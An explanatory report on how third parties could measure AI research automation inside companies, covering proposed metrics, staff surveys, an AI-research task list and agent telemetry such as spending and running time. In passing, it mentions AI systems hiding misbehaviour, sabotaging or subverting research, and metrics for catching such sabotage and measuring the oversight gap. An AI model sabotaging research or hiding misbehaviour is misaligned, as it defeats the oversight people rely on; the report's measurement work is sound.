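# Telemetry tools and staff surveys for outside study of AI research inside companies

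## What outsiders want to know about AI research inside companies

AI research automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their own models this way to build the next ones. They increasingly do so through agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, for example by writing and running code. Most of the evidence on how much of this work is automated is inside the companies. Some of it is telemetry, which is activity data that software records automatically, such as how long agents ran or how much code staff merged. The rest is what employees know, which a survey can collect by asking many of them the same questions.

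Third parties (researchers, evaluators, auditors and public bodies independent of the company they study) want access to both kinds of evidence. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates AI models and informs the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Epoch AI publishes data and analysis on trends in AI, from computing hardware to effects on the economy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches AI policy, and in March 2026 its researchers set out a plan for measuring AI research automation.

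### The stages of the work

That plan, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as a technique that might improve a model or a possible cause of some odd behaviour, and decide which to pursue. Second, they design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. Third, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run occupies many machines at once, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in. Finally, they analyse the results, which lead to new ideas.

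AI can enter research at any stage and to any depth, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 said that hypotheses were quick to produce and implementation was slow, but that both were crucial. Where AI enters therefore matters, since an agent that only writes code could free up much of a researcher's day and still leave the choice of what to study entirely to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes roughly this arrangement. The company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

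### What outsiders ask

The most basic question is how much of the work AI now does. It has no single answer, because the share of code that AI writes, the share of tasks that staff delegate entirely to AI, and the share of decisions that rely on AI advice can differ widely within one company.

Outsiders also ask whether more automation is making models improve faster, which it may not. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the outcome depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the whole would go only twice as fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies may even need the extra automation just to maintain their present pace.

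If progress does speed up, much depends on whether safety research speeds up with it. Chan and colleagues think it might lag because safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, and so may be harder to automate. Faster progress would also give everyone else less time to react. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) worry most about research accelerating enormously inside a company, in secret, with the public noticing little until the resulting systems start to operate outside it.

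Outsiders also want to know whether people can still oversee the work. Chan and colleagues count an actor as having oversight to the extent that it understands the research process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing what AI produces for errors. Their central term, the *oversight gap*, is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both quantities from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools a company could use, because a company can have the capacity and choose not to spend the money or time.

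A crude example with invented numbers shows how these quantities can change. Suppose agents produce 100 code changes a week that need careful review. Staff could review 90 of them but, under deadline pressure, review only 70, which leaves a gap of 30. A year later, the agents produce 300 such changes a week, and staff review 140 with the help of new AI review tools. Staff now oversee twice as much as before, but the gap has grown to 160.

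Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. If agents take over routine work, staff have more time for checking. But researchers who no longer touch the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a company may employ fewer of them. Each decision may also carry higher stakes once a new model brings a bigger jump in capability. How much oversight is needed depends on how one weighs safety against cost and speed, so Chan and colleagues look at changes in the need rather than its absolute level.

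### Why benchmarks and public data fall short

The most plentiful public evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks on which developers compare models. A benchmark can give an early sign that a model is capable of some piece of research work, before anyone relies on it for that work. But most of the benchmarks that Chan and colleagues reviewed covered software engineering, with little on choosing research ideas. Benchmarks also tend to test an AI system working alone on a clearly specified task, whereas real research has vague goals and runs across several projects at once. Models can become too capable for a benchmark to measure. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of all of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. Benchmark scores also don't measure how often human reviewers at a particular company miss errors made by AI.

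Forecasters have tried other substitutes. Some extend trends in compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Others extend trends in METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that both approaches rely on what is easy to measure. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to match a top researcher, and fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects with no clear criterion of success.

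The companies' internal data would help more, but the public depends almost wholly on what they choose to release. Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy. They explain that collecting the information takes effort that companies have little incentive to make, that the details of how a company uses its models may be a competitive advantage, and that a company may prefer to share whatever supports the story it tells investors. More information came out during 2026. OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of agents, and METR studied Anthropic from the inside. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

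Better data may not settle the disagreement between those who expect rapid acceleration and those who expect a plateau. At the workshop, participants on both sides could explain away contrary findings. Those who expected a plateau saw a lasting bottleneck in what the others considered a tooling problem that someone would soon fix. Both sides still agreed that the data were worth gathering.

### Fourteen metrics

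Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey-based ones from questions to staff, operational ones from monitoring research as it happens, and organisational ones from a company's structure, spending and rules.

| Group | Metric | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks | Automation, progress |
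| Experimental | AI compared with people and with human–AI teams | Automation, progress, oversight |
| Experimental | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | Oversight |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating on tasks | Oversight |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Automation, progress |
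| Survey-based | Staff views on AI use and productivity gains | Automation, progress, oversight |
| Survey-based | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Automation, oversight |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Automation, oversight |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Oversight |
| Operational | Real incidents of AI subverting research | Oversight |
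| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Automation, progress, oversight |
| Organisational | Division of compute among activities | Automation |
| Organisational | Compute as a share of research spending | Automation |
| Organisational | Actions AI may take, and with what approval | Automation, oversight |

No metric is reliable alone. A company might spend a larger share of its budget on compute because agents have replaced staff, or because chips have become more expensive. Combinations of metrics are more informative. For example, if AI plays a growing part in major decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-generated work, there is cause for concern regardless of the other metrics.

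Many of the metrics also lag behind events. Chan and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that AI could take over nearly every task while progress still depended on one that only people could do, such as setting the direction of research. The metrics would then show high automation and no acceleration. Once AI mastered that last task, progress might speed up sharply, but the metrics would barely change.

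Under the plan, companies would track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research, how it affects oversight, and how far automation has gone. Headcount and compute spending are easy places to start measuring automation, since companies already keep those records. Governments would build systems for confidential reporting and might publish only industry-wide totals.

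Third parties would estimate what they can from public sources and build instruments for companies to use. Chan and colleagues name three: software that tracks how researchers spend their time, surveys on productivity gains, and surveys on AI's role in high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run or deploying a model. They rate productivity surveys as easy to run and low in commercial sensitivity, but the answers are subjective. They rate information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it touches on a company's strategy.

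Outside involvement could make companies' figures easier to compare and trust. Figures can't be compared when each company defines its own task categories, and a company that fears government intervention might understate its automation. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about Anthropic's Mythos model by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also calls for a third party to survey or interview staff, managers and leaders, using standard methods across companies.

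### What telemetry and surveys can each capture

Telemetry can continuously record what happens across a whole company, when and how often, without relying on anyone's memory. It is weaker at measuring the value of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may write longer code for the same function, or staff may produce code they would not have thought worth writing by hand. Time-tracking software misses time spent thinking on a walk and the mental effort of reviewing an agent's output. Logs also cannot show what the same people would have achieved without AI, which is the most important comparison.

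The main reason to ask people is that they can at least attempt that comparison. They can also explain why they used AI, whether its advice changed a decision, and which parts of their job it doesn't affect. But they can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a METR experiment with open-source developers in early 2025, described in Kwa (2026), participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. People may also leave out gains from tasks that AI has fully taken over, because they may no longer think of those tasks as part of their job.

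Poor design makes staff surveys even less informative. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

### Three kinds of speed-up

Published figures on "speed-up" often measure different things. Suppose a baker develops new breads and, without a mixer, spends four hours of an eight-hour day kneading trial doughs and four hours on recipes, tasting and notes. A mixer does the kneading in a quarter of the time. The *task speed-up*, which is how many times faster one task goes with the tool than without it, is therefore 4. The work that used to fill the eight-hour day now takes five hours, so the baker gets 1.6 times as much done in a day. At an AI company, the equivalent of that 1.6 is the *researcher speed-up*,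 which is how many times more useful work a researcher does in the same time with AI than without it.

The oven, however, has room for only a quarter more trial loaves than last year. If the bread improves with each loaf baked, it now improves 1.25 times as fast. A company's *progress speed-up* is how many times faster its models improve than in an earlier reference period. Compute corresponds to the oven. A second oven would speed up improvement even without a mixer, so a progress speed-up alone is not enough to determine how much AI contributed.

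The same number can thus refer to different kinds of speed-up. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one. That is a task speed-up of 1.8, measured against older AI rather than no AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, also arrives at about 1.8, but for the overall pace of research and development at Anthropic. In this calculation, which not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with, eight times as much code might mean a researcher speed-up of about 2.8, which limited compute then reduces. METR's headline finding on Anthropic is a progress speed-up, which AP (2026) reported as development going around twice as fast as a year earlier.

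Survey answers easily mix these notions. In METR's survey of engineers and researchers, published in May (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of the work had changed by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Part of the difference may come from low-value tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick. Anthropic's own staff survey for Mythos gave a figure of 4, and Redwood Research complained that the company had not made clear what the number meant. Redwood Research estimates that AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast if the figure meant that AI raised staff productivity as much as working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's own guess at the researcher speed-up was about 1.55.

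## A common list of AI research tasks

Companies that define their own task categories can report the same figure for very different amounts of automation. Suppose two companies each report that AI does 80% of their coding, but one counts only new code while the other also counts debugging and code review. The second has probably handed over much more work. If the first adds debugging to its definition the following year, its figure may fall even though its staff rely on AI more than before. The same problem can arise between two teams in one company.

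A structured list of the tasks that make up AI research avoids this problem if everyone uses the same one. It also lets a third party compare telemetry with survey answers. Suppose a company's logs show that agents spent 5,000 hours last month fixing bugs. The third party can tell how valuable those hours were to the staff only if the survey asked about fixing bugs, rather than just "engineering".

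Economists who study jobs over long periods have to work with occupation lists that change. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares the tasks in American jobs in 1977 and 2018 using a common set of just over 300 occupations, because the older source has 12,374 detailed occupation codes and the newer one has 974. AI research changes much faster than most jobs, so a list of its tasks could go out of date in a year or two.

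### O\*NET and its limits

The standard task list for American jobs is the US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), which covers more than 900 occupations. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries in version 31.0 and classes tasks as core or supplemental. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains that much of the information comes from surveys of workers, who can add tasks missing from the standard list.

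Researchers already use O\*NET to sort records of AI use. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic researchers matched conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. They arranged the tasks in a hierarchy, with broad activities at the top, then matched summaries of the conversations to tasks using Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy. When several occupations shared a task, the researchers divided its conversations equally among those occupations.

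This works for the economy as a whole, but O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. The closest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first, which Epoch AI singles out, is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". This arguably describes both an agent correcting a typo in a script and a senior researcher working out why a new model keeps failing. A company could automate typo fixes but none of the senior researcher's work, and a log sorted by O\*NET task might not show the difference. The other 14 tasks are mostly just as vague, which is understandable in a database that has to cover the whole US economy.

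### Epoch AI's list

In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a list of tasks that covers only AI research. They drew it from existing literature and their own brainstorming, and published it in Epoch AI's newsletter for more informal and opinionated pieces, so it represents their views rather than the organisation's. The list has over sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The categories roughly follow the four stages in GovAI's plan, but they separate designing an experiment from building it and add communication.

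Each category has inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, covers carrying out training runs and also releasing AI systems to the public. Its input might be a finished benchmark with all the software and machines needed to use it, and its output the final results. The category has three subcategories:

- monitoring runs
- operating the hardware, which means keeping large clusters of machines healthy, busy and quick to recover
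- keeping models available, fast and stable for their users

The next level down lists the individual tasks. "Monitoring runs" covers watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and correcting faulty runs. It makes sense to list these separately because staff might let an agent watch a training run overnight long before they let it change the settings and restart a run that has already cost millions of dollars.

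Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task if AI might plausibly take over parts of it at very different times. They also made finer divisions where the work depends on research "taste", or judgement about what is worth pursuing. An example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the training a model gets after its initial training on large amounts of data. People disagree about how soon AI will be good at such decisions, so it helps to track them separately.

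They considered arranging the list by stage of model development instead (initial training, post-training, and running finished models). But a task such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times, and some tasks would have had no obvious place.

Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The table paraphrases the scale and illustrates it with invented examples of monitoring a training run.

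| Rating | AI's part in the task | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | Staff watch the graphs themselves |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how people work | A researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person reviews everything | AI summarises the overnight logs, and a researcher checks the summary against them |
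| 3 | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions | An agent investigates each fault that a researcher assigns to it |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves | An agent watches the run, diagnoses faults and proposes a restart for a researcher to approve |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent restarts the run itself |

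When a benchmark score rises, the list can also help show which parts of the job the improvement covers. Survey designers can use it to ask researchers what they gain from AI on each task. Epoch AI also suggests using the list to sort a company's internal AI logs by task, as OpenAI has since done with its agent logs.

Two companies with the same task list would still get different results if they used different rules for sorting logs. *Working with AI* (2025), which also sorted conversations by O\*NET activities, distinguishes the user's goal from the AI's action. When someone asks a chatbot how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use it. If a researcher asks an agent how to launch a training run, the log could likewise go under running experiments or under explaining things to colleagues.

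Logs may also be sorted into categories that are too general. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for and compared the results with measures from chat logs. They found that the log-based measures tend to put too many conversations into generic activities common to many occupations. A chat often doesn't show what the work was for. In a log of AI research, a request to tidy up some code might be part of a major experiment or of making a chart for a presentation.

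### What "share automated" can mean

A third party can use a task list to calculate what share of the tasks AI has automated, but the result depends heavily on how much weight each task gets. In the invented example below, a team's work consists of ten tasks, which took 100 staff hours a week before AI. AI now does six of them at level 5, and people do the other four with some advice from AI. The last column counts tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

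| Task | Now done by | Weekly staff hours before AI | Weekly AI tokens now (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write experiment code | AI | 12 | 50 |
| Fix bugs | AI | 8 | 25 |
| Launch runs | AI | 2 | 2 |
| Monitor runs | AI | 4 | 8 |
| Plot results | AI | 2 | 3 |
| Draft weekly summaries | AI | 2 | 2 |
| Choose research questions | People | 15 | 2 |
| Design experiments | People | 20 | 4 |
| Interpret results | People | 20 | 3 |
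| Decide which methods to scale up | People | 15 | 1 |

The team's work is 60% automated when measured by number of tasks, 30% by the staff hours the tasks took before automation, and 90% by tokens. All three figures are correct, but each weights the tasks differently.

The 60% measures how many kinds of work AI can take on. It gives launching runs, which took two hours a week, the same weight as designing experiments, which took twenty. It also depends on how finely the list is divided. Splitting "write experiment code" into three tasks would raise the share to 67%, while splitting "design experiments" into three would lower it to 50%. Epoch AI chose to divide matters of taste more finely, which lowers any share calculated by number of tasks as long as people still decide those matters.

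The share of the staff's old workload that AI has taken over should be measured using the hours each task took before automation. If six of the ten tasks are now automated and they used to take 30% of staff hours, AI has taken over 30% of the old workload. If the remaining four tasks take as long as before, the researcher speed-up is about 1.4 (100 hours divided by 70). Weighting by current hours would give a share close to zero, because staff now spend almost no time on the six automated tasks.

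Good figures for those earlier hours may not exist. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use O\*NET survey answers about how often workers do each task to estimate how workers divide their time. The estimates depend on the assumption that all tasks within an occupation take equally long. That would be a poor assumption for AI research, where launching a run may take minutes and designing an experiment may take days.

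The 90% is the share of the team's AI use that goes to automated tasks, which is helpful for planning how much compute agents will need. It is a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced, because it gives no weight to tasks done without AI. If the staff stopped asking AI for advice on their own four tasks, the share would rise to 100% without AI taking over anything new. It would also rise if an agent spent all night failing to fix a bug.

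Any choice of weights also requires a rule for tasks that AI only helps with. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) uses a measure that gives full weight to automated use and half weight to assistive use, then averages across tasks by the time each takes. If designing experiments and interpreting results counted as assisted in the invented team, this rule would raise the share by hours from 30% to 50%. A company that publishes a "share automated" should therefore state its weights and its rule for partial automation, and preferably publish the figures for each task so that others can recalculate the share.

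### Missing tasks and changing work

The ratings on Epoch AI's list are the weakest part of the proposal. They are the writers' own judgements, which they call quite subjective, and they suggest that internal benchmarks might do better. A single rating can also hide large differences between people. Bick and colleagues found that, for most tasks where workers use AI, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it. A rating of 3 could mean that everyone at a company works closely with AI on a task, or that half the staff have automated it and the rest barely use AI. Asking many employees about each task would show which is true.

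The list may have gaps, since it came from literature and brainstorming. Even an established list such as O\*NET can lack many tasks, as a Stanford University project found. In *TaskNet*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) used an interview system to collect accounts of everyday work from 132 people in six occupations. With the help of software, they condensed the resulting 2,726 task reports into 202 statements, of which 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing description. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted all 202, though Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, notes that this doesn't mean they are all in the public database.

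The researchers tested the new list, TaskNet, on reports from workers whose accounts were not used to build it. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks these workers described, and O\*NET covered 79%. The gap was much smaller for activities in job advertisements, where TaskNet covered 72.5% and O\*NET 70.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). TaskNet matched only 75% of the 118 tasks that O\*NET lists for the six occupations. Interviews may therefore miss about 30 tasks that the older method found, unless workers no longer do them.

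Using TaskNet instead of O\*NET raised some estimates of how exposed occupations are to AI and lowered others. So an incomplete list has no simple correction, such as assuming the true level of automation is always higher. For AI research, a third party could interview company staff in the same way and add the tasks they mention to Epoch AI's list, but would need the company's cooperation.

Even a complete list goes out of date as AI takes over more of the work. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise the main findings, which human researchers need but AI systems might not, because they might have other ways to share what they have learned. If the invented team stopped needing its weekly summaries and dropped them from the list, AI's share by number of tasks would fall from 60% to 56%, although AI would be doing no less of the remaining work.

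New tasks appear as well. EconoTimes reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, said AI had created or reshaped five TaskNet tasks. They included designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-written legal material. People may also take on work from other occupations. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found that tasks outside a worker's usual occupation can become a regular part of how that person uses AI. At an AI company, a researcher might start building data tools that an engineer used to provide. Sorting the same month's data by both the old and new lists whenever the list changes can help keep figures comparable, because it shows how much of a jump comes from the new list.

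That remedy won't help if AI systems come to do research in ways that don't resemble human work. They might, for example, run thousands of small experiments without anyone choosing a research question in the usual sense. Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge that a list of today's human tasks would then miss the important developments entirely. They also don't know which tasks AI would have to automate before progress accelerated sharply, so no score on the list can serve as a warning that this is about to happen.

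## Records left by AI agents, code and computing use

Agents produce records as they work. When a researcher asks an agent to repair a training script, software can store when the agent started and stopped, which model it ran on, how many tokens it generated, which files it changed and how often the researcher stepped in. To turn millions of these entries into a few publishable figures, a company has to capture the events, attribute each one to a team or an agent, sort them by task, add them up and report the totals. The choices it makes in these steps can greatly change the figures.

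### From log entries to summary tables

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Suppose a researcher starts an agent at nine o'clock, and it immediately starts three subagents to take on parts of its task. If all four run until eleven, the log should show eight hours of running time, or one agent-workday. A system that captured only the agent the researcher started would record two of those hours.

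Software then has to link the subagents to the first agent, that agent to the researcher, and the researcher to a team. This is easy when someone opens a session by hand, but harder when an agent starts on a nightly schedule or works for several teams at once.

It also isn't always obvious what counts as agent use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, Codex used at least one external tool in 60.3% of turns (a turn is one request and the AI's work in response), but ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, also did so in 21.9%. A company that counted all Codex use, and nothing else, as agent use would therefore miss some agent work and include some plain conversation.

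The sorting is usually done by a classifier, here an AI model that reads each request or session and assigns it to a category. Johnston and colleagues used one that categorizes by the outcome the user asked for and ignores the tools the agent used along the way. A rule like this matters because one exchange can fit several categories, as with the question about how to print a document.

Small classification errors matter most for rare tasks. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sessions are about planning research, and a classifier recognises 90% of them, or 180. If it also mislabels 3% of the other 9,800 sessions as planning, or 294, planning appears to make up 4.74% of sessions when the true share is 2%. An analyst who knows both rates can recover the true share by subtracting 3% from the reported 4.74% and dividing the result by 0.87, the difference between 90% and 3%. But the analyst first needs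 someone to measure those rates by labelling a sample of sessions by hand.

Usage figures also depend on how researchers combine data from different people. Among engineers at organisations that use OpenAI's products, Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens, with ChatGPT producing the rest, but 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens combined. The figures differ because the average gives every engineer equal weight, including the many who never open Codex, while heavy users dominate the combined total.

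A third party could control all these choices without ever seeing the logs. It would define an agent, a session, an hour of running time and an intervention. It would also supply the classifier and some invented sessions with the correct label for each. Company engineers would run the classifier on the company's own machines, first on the invented sessions to confirm that it works there. Company staff would then label a few hundred real sessions by hand so that the third party could learn the classifier's error rates. Only summary tables would leave the company, showing figures such as the number of sessions and agent-hours for each task in each month. The company would leave a cell blank if it covered too few people. OpenAI already does something similar in its chart of agents' success rates, which omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

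The third party would still have to trust that the company had fed in all its logs, which only an audit could check. It would also need to keep the same version of the AI model behind the classifier. Otherwise, if the company upgraded that model in July, some of the measured change between June and August would come from the upgrade.

### Studying logs without reading them

Logs of agent work contain private messages and trade secrets, so even inside a company few people should read them. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, has an AI model read each conversation with Claude and describe a few attributes, such as the task the user wanted done, without names or other personal details. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Clio drops groups with too few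 users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information before analysts see them.

Clio forms its groups from the data, so it can find kinds of work that would help fill the gaps in Epoch AI's task list. But Clio's safeguards protect people, and a company also wants to protect its research. A group titled "fixing memory errors in the new attention method" identifies no one but could still reveal to a competitor what the company is building. Fixed categories such as "write experiment code" reveal much less. A company could use a system like Clio internally to find missing tasks and send a third party only totals for agreed categories.

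Johnston and colleagues used fixed categories to study Codex use. They compared people with personal accounts, people at organisations and OpenAI's own workers. Automated classifiers produced the aggregate data without any researcher reading the messages. One classifier sorts users into developers, general knowledge workers and personal users. To check it, they compared its labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees. It labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. This suggests that the classifier can tell engineers from sales staff, but telling the design of an experiment from its implementation is harder, so a classifier for AI research would need its own test.

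Another classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. It covered a random 0.1% of personal accounts, all from users who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI's summary of the findings, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), describes the time estimates as directional rather than exact.

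The study is a useful model for the technique but a less useful one for independent research. Two of its six authors hold posts at Columbia Business School and the Wharton School, but they worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI.

### Spending on agents

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on its researchers, in September and November 2026. The table shows the measures that appear in some form in both.

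| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at API prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| The same at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | Over half of successes needed human intervention | 35% succeeded without human intervention |

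The dollar figures are probably the easiest to produce, since a company that sells access to its models already counts tokens. API prices are what outside developers pay to use a model through their own software. OpenAI's own costs will differ, so the $2,400 a day measures how much the median researcher uses agents, not what OpenAI spends. If the figure refers to working days and a year has 250 of them, that usage comes to $600,000 a year at API prices.

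Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted trend lines whose slope can change at certain dates, and the title gives the recent rate. The rise from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October fits that rate well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median rose 62% and the 90th percentile 105% between September and October.

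Spending can rise without an increase in work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that, besides more activity, the rise could reflect researchers moving to more expensive models, changes in how the models behave, or changes in the software that gives them tools and manages their steps. If an agent fixes the same bug with the same number of tokens, but uses a model that costs three times as much per token, the recorded spending triples.

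Counting tokens instead of spending removes the effect of prices. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the median user in its research department was generating 56 times as many output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. But a model that writes out longer reasoning before each answer also generates more tokens, whether or not the answer improves.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

Running time is closer to an everyday idea of work. OpenAI reported that before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human workday.

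That could mean about three agents working alongside each researcher during office hours. An agent running day and night completes three agent-workdays every 24 hours, so it could also mean a little more than one such agent per researcher.

The figure of 3.1 is an average for the whole organisation, so it also doesn't show how agent use is divided among staff. If nine of ten researchers each ran one agent for eight hours and the tenth ran 22 agents for the same time, the total would be 72 + 176 = 248 hours, or 24.8 each (3.1 × 8). Use at OpenAI seems to be uneven. Johnston and colleagues found that, among all of the company's employees in June, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours in a day. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, or roughly three agents running around the clock.

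The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, so it doesn't mean that researchers got 3.1 times as much done or that agents did the work of 3.1 people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that several agents can run at once, so the figure doesn't mean that one AI did more than three human days of research in a day. An hour of running time counts the same whether the agent finds a subtle error, repeats something another agent has already tried, or waits for a test to finish. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to 1.55 even though the agents had become faster.

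Daily running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays (45.6 hours) per researcher in October, after an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The apparent 84% growth since mid-August may be inaccurate, because the September figure was per workday of human labour and the October one, as reported, is per researcher per day. These measures can differ because agents can work at weekends. If a researcher works five days a week and an agent runs 20 hours a day for all seven, the agent completes 17.5 agent-workdays a week, which is 3.5 per day that the researcher works but 2.5 per calendar day.

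Even so, running time seems to have grown much more slowly than spending, which roughly quadrupled for the median researcher. The comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other a median, but researchers moving to more expensive models would produce this kind of gap.

### How many agents at once

The number of agents a researcher runs at the same time can show a change in how people work that total running time would not. A researcher with one agent may watch it work, but with six the job becomes more like managing a team.

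Johnston and colleagues counted two Codex turns as concurrent if they ran in different threads (separate conversations) and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. They recorded each user's highest number of concurrent turns in one week of June 2026. Among OpenAI users, 28.6% reached five or more and 10.7% never went above one, compared with about two thirds of users outside the company who never did. The Rundown AI notes that by the November report, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents.

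Peak concurrency makes heavy use look more common than it is, since a researcher who runs four agents for five minutes and one for the rest of the day has a peak of four. Counting subagents, as OpenAI did in its September concurrency figures, creates a bigger problem. If a new version of Codex splits every task among three subagents, a researcher who still gives it one task at a time will reach a peak of four without managing any more work. It would be better to publish separate counts for agents that people start and agents that other agents start.

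### What agents work on, and how often they succeed

For its September report, OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent tokens using Epoch AI's task list. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of output tokens.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because token counts understate the importance of decisions. A decision to replace one training method with another may take only a paragraph to write down but commit the company to weeks of work, while a routine data script can run to thousands of tokens. To find out how much agents influence such decisions, a third party would have to ask the people who make them.

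Some evidence from outside the agent logs supports the growth in technical help. OpenAI found that posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This is good evidence because it reflects a change in what people do, which could not result from a model writing more text.

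To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether other agents had delivered what researchers asked for. The company grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

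Leaving out uncertain cases probably makes the agents look more capable than they are. It is easy to check whether a script runs but hard to check whether an analysis drew the right lesson from an experiment, so the tasks that remain may well be those that suit agents best.

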